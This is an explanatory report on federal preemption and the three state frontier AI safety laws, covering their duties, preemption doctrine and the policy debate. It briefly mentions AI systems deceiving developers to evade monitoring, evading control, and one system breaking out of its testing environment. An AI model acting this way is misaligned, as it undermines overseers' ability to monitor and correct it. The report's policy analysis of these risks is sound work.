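# Federal preemption and the future of state frontier AI safety laws

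## What state frontier AI laws require and how federal law can displace state law

Frontier AI safety laws impose safety duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted such laws: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not yet passed a federal equivalent. The state laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state government. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to replace state laws like these with a single national standard, using executive orders, lawsuits, funding conditions and federal legislation.

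Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Which safety duties on frontier developers would survive depends on what the state laws require and on the legal form preemption takes. A federal statute could remove every state duty without replacing any of them, write the same duties into federal law, or keep the state laws and let states add more.

### The template that the three laws share

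California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, and the other two laws repeat most of its wording. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started from a different draft. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that draft on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes this complaint from her signing memorandum. The amendment aligned New York's law with California's. Illinois then adopted the same core in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and added audits. Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Capitol News Illinois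 reported.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This tier includes companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

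All three laws concern catastrophic risk and little else. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination, privacy or most consumer harms. The federal preemption campaign targets state AI laws in general, and the frontier statutes are a small part of what a broad federal ban would displace. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo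 as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) cites a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai of 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025.

The central duty is to have a safety framework. A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a document describing, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it manages risk from models that it uses only inside the company. It must review the framework every year. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. No state official approves the framework, and none of the three laws sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back. Because the developer must comply with its framework, it faces a penalty if it publishes one and then ignores it. It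 may change the framework, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. The statute mainly makes this practice permanent and enforceable. If it were no longer in force and nothing replaced it, companies would probably not take down their frameworks immediately, but they could drop or ignore them without breaking a frontier safety law.

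Several smaller duties accompany the framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers' reports must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith.

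| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers covered | All frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts research at accredited colleges | All frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones |
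| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for "large" | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and comply with it | Same, with handling described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
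| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for filings and fees | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for filings and fees |
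| Enacted text | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

All three laws require incident reports and basic transparency reports from every frontier developer, but their main civil penalties apply only to large ones. A company with modest revenues that trained a model above the threshold and then concealed an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

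### Incidents, filings, audits and whistleblowers

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers only four events: someone accesses or alters model weights without authorisation, or steals them, and death or bodily injury results; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results; or a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone is harmed. A company whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to file an incident report under any of the three laws if the thieves had not yet harmed anyone with them.

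The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more than the definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The 72-hour period can also start sooner, once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer operating in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027.

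New York's amended act also creates something close to a standing regulator. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance supervisor, will collect a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer and charge developers for the cost of running the scheme. The statement must list the company's main owners and be renewed every two years, and no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The office may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties can grow without new legislation. Illinois copied the filing requirement, with annual renewal, but the operative sections of its act grant no comparable general rulemaking power.

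Illinois's law is distinctive in requiring an independent audit. A large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

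The enacted text supports a narrower reading of these audits than Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes them as safety audits of frontier models. The auditor tests compliance with the act's framework section, including the developer's own framework, and does not certify that a model is safe. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Because audits start only in 2028, a federal statute passed during 2027 could remove the only audit duty in the three laws before it took effect.

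California and Illinois both protect whistleblowers by forbidding frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's law gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that the protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, and the court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

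### Where the state laws already defer to federal rules

Each state's law also lets developers satisfy its incident-reporting requirements by following a designated federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated rule then counts as complying with SB 53's incident-reporting section, but the law's requirements for the framework, transparency reports and whistleblower protections still apply. New York's clause also covers only incident reporting, but it requires the developer to send the New York office a copy of every incident report when it files with the federal authorities.

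The Illinois clause is broader, since a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with the entire act. Its conditions are also stricter, because the state may designate only a rule that addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and requires independent audits equivalent to or stricter than Illinois's own.

Suppose a federal agency required incident reports within ten days but did not require audits. California could accept the rule, since ten days is stricter than its own fifteen-day deadline. New York could hardly treat ten days as equivalent to its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois would have to refuse because the rule does not require an audit.

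The states still enforce these laws. In all three, a developer that chooses to comply by meeting a federal standard and then falls short of it violates state law. Because the states may designate guidance documents as well as binding rules, a standard that is voluntary under federal law could become enforceable under California law.

SB 53 yields to federal authority in two further ways. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, as the Constitution already requires. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. A federal agency buying AI models might therefore use contract terms to exempt its supplier from one of the state's duties without an act of Congress. It is unclear how much of SB 53 an agency could override this way.

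### How preemption works

States chose to include the clauses just described, but preemption applies whether or not a state agrees to it. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's law provides. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied, and divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. In every case, courts first ask what Congress intended.

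Only a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress, can preempt state law. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* explains that an executive order alone cannot. State AI laws remain binding until such a federal law takes effect or a court issues an injunction against them. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells who advises companies on AI rules, told S&P Global that a company complying with a state law should continue to do so.

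Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would forbid states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from her office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of its targets. The same section would preserve laws of general application, rules on how people deploy and use AI, laws protecting minors, and each state's rules for its own purchases. Lawyers call such a list a savings clause, and a one-page guide from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) notes that its effect depends heavily on the exact wording. The summary's list of forbidden subjects omits whistleblower protection, so California and Illinois could argue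 that their protections survive. All three state acts are severable, so if one duty is preempted, the others could remain in force.

Field preemption arises when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left no room for the states to regulate. If Congress created a federal licence for frontier models, with a full set of standards for testing, release and reporting, a court could hold that it preempted Illinois's audit requirement, even if developers could comply with both. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held on this ground that Arizona could not make it a state crime to break a federal registration rule for foreign nationals, even though the state rule repeated the federal one.

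Two Supreme Court cases on nuclear power show the limits of field preemption. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court upheld a California statute that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency had found adequate means of disposing of spent fuel. The state's reasons were economic and so fell outside the field. California could not make the same argument for SB 53, which is entirely about catastrophic risk. *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) is more encouraging for the states. The Court allowed punitive damages under state law for a laboratory worker's contamination with plutonium, partly because Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured in nuclear accidents. By the same reasoning, ordinary injury suits against AI developers might survive even if federal law displaced every state reporting duty.

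Conflict preemption has two branches. Impossibility preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws. For example, if a federal order barred a developer from disclosing an incident to anyone but one federal agency for 30 days, the developer could not also report it to New York within 72 hours. Courts read "impossible" broadly, and have found impossibility even where the company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule or could have stopped selling the product. Obstacle preemption applies when a state law obstructs a federal purpose. For example, if Congress set up a single confidential reporting office so that developers would speak freely, a court might find that also requiring a report to Illinois, which may share it with other agencies, defeats that purpose.

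The obstacle branch is the most contested part of the doctrine. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it as inconsistent with the Constitution because, in his view, it lets judges strike down state laws for clashing with purposes that Congress never put into the text. It also makes drafting risky, because an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. A state law outside the clause's scope may still be preempted if a court finds that it conflicts with federal law.

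Under the presumption against preemption, courts do not read a federal statute as overriding the states' traditional power to protect health and safety unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The presumption gives states only weak protection, because the Supreme Court has invoked it in some cases and ignored it in others, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since followed that view, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. Whether a federal statute displaces state frontier AI laws will therefore probably depend more on its wording than on the presumption.

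A challenger can also attack a state law under the dormant commerce clause, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Judges have inferred this rule from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, and it forbids states to discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it.

### Ceilings, floors and moratoria

Congress might preempt the state laws in several ways, which differ in what would replace them. It could set a ceiling, which is a federal rule that states may not exceed, or a floor, which is a federal minimum that they may exceed. It could also impose a moratorium, which bans state regulation for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces it.

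If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, the effect on state deadlines would depend on whether the rule was a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling would override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois and leave developers with roughly the deadline California sets now. A floor would extend the 15-day duty to the whole country but keep the two 72-hour deadlines in force. A moratorium with no federal rule would suspend all three state deadlines, and developers would have no frontier-specific deadline anywhere until the moratorium expired.

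Whether a federal ceiling is worse for safety than a floor depends largely on where Congress sets it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from going further on the subjects it covers, but it would also require an annual compliance audit of large developers. That would preserve the substance of Illinois's most demanding duty in federal law, so it would no longer depend on one state. If Congress required no audit, a ceiling would end that duty, while a floor would let Illinois keep it.

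Congress usually sets a floor by adding a sentence that protects stricter state rules. The Congressional Research Service primer cites the federal hazardous-waste statute, which preserves state requirements "more stringent" than the federal regulations. Mixed forms are also possible. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, combines a national standard with a ban on state regulation aimed specifically at AI model development that ends three years after enactment. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the draft would not affect state laws of general applicability or those governing what happens after a model's deployment. Such a statute would suspend the state frontier laws for three years, and the federal text would determine developers' duties during that time.

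### Timeline

- May 2025: The House Energy and Commerce Committee publishes budget text that would block the enforcement of state AI laws for a limited time, a proposal analysed by Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2026.
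- 11 December 2025: After an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill fails, President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, summarised for Vermont's legislature.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act; she signs the amendment on 27 March 2026, a sequence set out in the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
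- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, according to Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality*.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315.
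- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with control to pass in January 2027.
- December 2026: SB 53 is in force, RAISE and SB 315 are weeks from taking effect, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, predicts that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

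## The case for one national rule that replaces state laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that frontier AI is a national product with national risks, so Congress alone should write the rules for developing it. They include the White House, Republican sponsors such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Jay Obernolte, much of the technology industry and some Democrats. Some supporters want Congress to impose safety duties much like those in state laws, while others want it to impose hardly any.

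### The White House framework of March 2026

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under this proposal, states could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". They also could not penalize developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning power over data centers and the rules for their own use of AI.

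A ban on state regulation of AI development would displace the core of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and the White House proposes little to replace it. It wants national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, and to plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. It does not propose published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, and it asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress enacted these recommendations as written, developers would lose their state duties on catastrophic risk without any federal duties to replace them.

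### The strictest state governs everyone

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer sells the same model across the country instead of training a separate version for each state. If one state demands a change to the model or to the safety process behind it, the developer must make that change for every customer or leave the state. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, conclude that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the most restrictive state's law. S&P Global reported that two House Republicans made the same complaint about RAISE in a February 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, saying that the act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

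Critics object to state AI laws partly on democratic grounds, because Texans cannot vote out the Illinois legislators whose audit rule shapes a product that Texans use. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, therefore urged Congress in testimony to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond state borders without waiting for the courts to do so. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), Obernolte said he wants the federal government to "go first" and define the "lanes" in which states may act.

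Critics can accept that a strict state sets the national rule but deny that companies then face fifty rules. When state requirements differ only in strictness, as the deadlines for incident reports do, a company that meets the strictest one meets them all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state bills with international and industry schemes and finds the same four measures throughout: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The most demanding state proposals failed, and those that became law mostly resemble what companies were already doing. None of the three acts specifies how to train a model, so none requires a separate version for one state.

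OpenAI has come to treat state lawmaking as workable. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents startups, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar state bills. OpenAI described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

The overlap may not last. New York's new office can write its own rules, and CSIS also examined pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, of which Michigan's would require outside evaluations. CSIS warns that small differences in definitions and scope have often become serious obstacles to legislation. A developer would face a much harder problem if one state required something that another forbade, but the core duties of the three existing acts do not conflict in that way. The strictest-state argument therefore applies better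 to possible future laws than to current ones.

### How large the patchwork is

Supporters of a single national rule usually measure the patchwork of state laws by counting bills. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, writes that more than 1,000 state bills throttle investment and burden small business. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills and spoke of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". Hayden (2026) quotes Sacks's remarks in *Patchwork or Consensus?* to dispute them.

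MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, up from 634 in 2024. But most bills fail, and many of those that pass fund research, restrict deepfakes or govern how state agencies use AI. An earlier MultiState tally, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), recorded 136 enacted laws by late November. Hayden, who relied partly on that tally in writing for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

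| What the count includes | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced in 2025 | 1,208 | MultiState |
| AI-related bills enacted in 2025 | 144 | MultiState |
| Laws enacted in 2025, to late November, that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden |
| Laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 with specific rules for developers or deployers | 33, in 12 states | Hayden |
| Frontier safety laws enacted by December 2026 | 3 | The state acts |

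Other counts of state AI bills also shrink when limited to bills on frontier models or bills that place specific requirements on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI and put 2.9 percent, or about six, in its category for frontier or foundation models. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills* estimates that about 40 percent of the bills in the headline figure are not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest place no specific requirements on developers. By those estimates, about 60 of 1,000 bills would place specific requirements on developers.

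Some people who once dismissed the headline number have since become more worried. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* described the vast majority of the 2025 measures as harmless, but said early signs from the new legislative sessions made a true patchwork "not only possible, but perhaps even likely". Much of the growth since then has been in rules for chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* reports that by mid-2026, 14 states under one-party control, eight of them Republican, had passed laws that year on companion chatbots or similar products.

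A ceiling on frontier safety rules would not affect those chatbot laws. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the draft Great American AI Act, which would put the states' frontier approach into federal law but leave much of the patchwork of state laws intact. The number of AI bills may justify broad preemption, but it has little bearing on whether Congress should displace the three frontier laws.

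### What compliance costs

Obernolte told a Washington conference in 2025 that Google has "buildings full of lawyers" to handle fifty sets of rules, but that "two people in a garage trying to start the next Google" cannot handle them (Route Fifty, *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws*, 2025). Legal work is largely a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies can therefore protect them from competitors.

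The Chamber produced the largest estimate in-house. Crenshaw and Richards began with a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The Chamber then used REMI, a commercial economic model, to apply Colorado's requirements nationwide. It estimated that slower AI investment by small businesses would eliminate 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1 percent nationally, as the institute projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

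These figures do not measure the cost of rules that differ from state to state, because the Chamber modeled a single strict law in force everywhere. A federal ceiling with Colorado's content would be such a law. Most of the projected loss also depends on the assumed fall in productivity. The Colorado law covers businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring, a far larger group than frontier developers.

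ACT (2025), a trade association for app developers, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. This estimate has the same limits, since it covers the cost of regulation and does not isolate the extra cost of differences among state laws.

A closer comparison for frontier duties is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for between zero and 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. The Chamber,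 TechNet and another trade group told the bureau that its estimate was far too low. One technology executive put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company.

Even the top of that range is about 0.16 percent of annual revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold. The comparison is rough because the federal proposal did not require a published safety framework or an independent audit, and the audit may be the most expensive duty in the Illinois act. Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". He tested the official figure by asking three AI chatbots to play compliance officers, and their estimates of the first-year work for this rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. By contrast, California's official assessment of its new privacy rules put first-year costs at $835 million for automated decision-making alone and estimated that as many as 52,326 businesses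 could be covered.

The small-firm argument is much stronger against broad laws on the use of AI than against frontier laws, because a two-person startup cannot afford to train a frontier model and most of the duties in frontier laws fall only on large developers. Some sponsors of federal preemption make the same point about their own bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups.

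### Catastrophic risk as a national security matter

The catastrophes that the three state acts address would not stop at state borders, and foreign governments might cause or exploit them. To tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator may need classified knowledge of weapon design, which a state emergency office or banking regulator does not normally have. Federal agencies can also respond in ways that states cannot, through intelligence work, export controls and diplomacy. On this view, separate state reporting systems add little knowledge and give more people access to sensitive information.

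Events in 2026 gave this argument more weight. In April, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered government review of the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Obernolte wants CAISI to build a "regulatory toolbox" for other federal regulators and wants to combine this with preemption of the states, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*.

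Federal expertise is a reason for federal agencies to test models, but it does not by itself explain why California should stop requiring companies to publish a safety plan. State officials enforce such plans but do not evaluate the models. The federal arrangements also depend on developers' consent, since the executive order that followed the Mythos episode created only a voluntary framework for early access. The security argument is strongest for detailed test results and reports of stolen model weights, which might well be safer in one secure federal office than in several state ones, and weakest for documents that companies must publish by law.

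### Competition with China

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, calls AI a race that will decide whose values govern the technology worldwide. In a 2025 opening statement (reproduced in the committee's *Sen. Cruz*), he warned that if China wins, the world risks an order "built on surveillance and coercion". In a close race, small delays matter, and reconciling contradictory state rules takes engineers' time away from improving models. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) adds that Chinese companies work under a single national framework.

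None of these advocates measures how much the frontier laws slow American developers. The cost figures above suggest that the delay is small for companies of that size. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic released Mythos, so the law did not stop a major advance, though one release cannot show how much sooner it might have come without the law. The federal government has itself restricted AI commerce more directly than any of the state acts do. On 12 June, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

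The comparison with China also gives less support for light regulation than its advocates often want. Fortune concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". If China's advantage comes from coherent rules, Congress could match it with a demanding national law as easily as with a weak one.

### Which supporters want a federal safety rule

Cruz wants lighter regulation at both the state and federal levels. He has called for an end to "often-conflicting" state rules and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations if they accepted responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers. Technology companies welcomed the White House's opposition to a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls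 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the trade group NetChoice objected that the audits and data sharing in the draft Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets. Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute insists in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal framework be "a unifying, preemptive statute".

In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute also prefers a light national rule. It backs the March framework as a starting point but accepts that some state AI laws can remain.

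Rep. Jay Obernolte has moved toward a national rule that imposes real duties. He now describes the 2025 moratorium as "a messaging amendment" that he never expected to leave committee, and he told Route Fifty that preemption and federal regulation should come in the same bill. His FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, defended the bill by pointing to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said in the release from Obernolte's office that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

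The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both favor a uniform federal standard. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would preempt state laws that conflict with it, but Hayden notes that it would let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers.

All four arguments favor a single national rule, but they don't determine how strict it should be. A legislator who accepts all four could still support either the White House's recommendations or the FRONTIER Act. The midterms make that choice harder to avoid, because a Democratic Congress will want more regulation than the president does. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push any bill toward lighter regulation.

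## The case for state authority above a federal minimum

Many defenders of state AI laws also want a federal safety law. They want Congress to set minimum duties for every frontier developer and let states add stricter ones. Until Congress sets that minimum, they want it to leave state laws alone. These defenders include dozens of state attorneys general, state legislators of both parties, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and some members of Congress.

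In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a federal frontier safety bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The privacy group EPIC called the White House framework of March 2026 "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

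### Support in both parties

An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) pointed out that Utah, a reliably Republican state, was the first to face serious pressure from the administration over AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and nearly the same revenue threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, add a child protection plan for popular chatbots and report safety incidents within 15 days.

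On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reason. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House officials had also pressed the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, to drop it and had offered no changes that would satisfy them. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the Utah House then set the bill aside without a final vote, and that its Republican speaker said he understood the administration's concerns. But Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said a week after the memo that states must have a role in regulating AI, according to the newsletter Model Republic.

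In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Defying the White House evidently did not keep him from winning, though the result does not prove that voters wanted his AI bill, since many things affect a primary. The same month he joined 203 state legislators from 42 states in a letter opposing the draft Great American AI Act.

That letter was one of a series. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, attorneys general opposed preemption twice in 2025, first in the budget bill and then in the annual defense bill. The National Association of Attorneys General sent the defense bill letter. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* covers another letter, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Americans for Responsible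 Innovation, an advocacy group, organized the state legislators, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* and the group's own *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* (MacKenzie). A letter from House Democrats, published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025), lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents of the 2025 moratorium. The latest joint letter, described in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), also requests federal safety rules.

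| Date | Signatories | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | Against the moratorium in the budget bill | Kelley Drye |
| June 2025 | More than 260 state legislators | Against the same moratorium | StateScoop |
| June 2025 | 17 Republican governors | Against the same moratorium | Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui |
| November 2025 | More than 290 state legislators | Against preemption in the defense bill | MacKenzie |
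| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | Against preemption in the defense bill | National Association of Attorneys General |
| 17 December 2025 | 23 attorneys general | Against preemption by the FCC | Data Privacy + Security Insider |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 state legislators | Against three years of preemption in the draft Great American AI Act | Broadband Breakfast |
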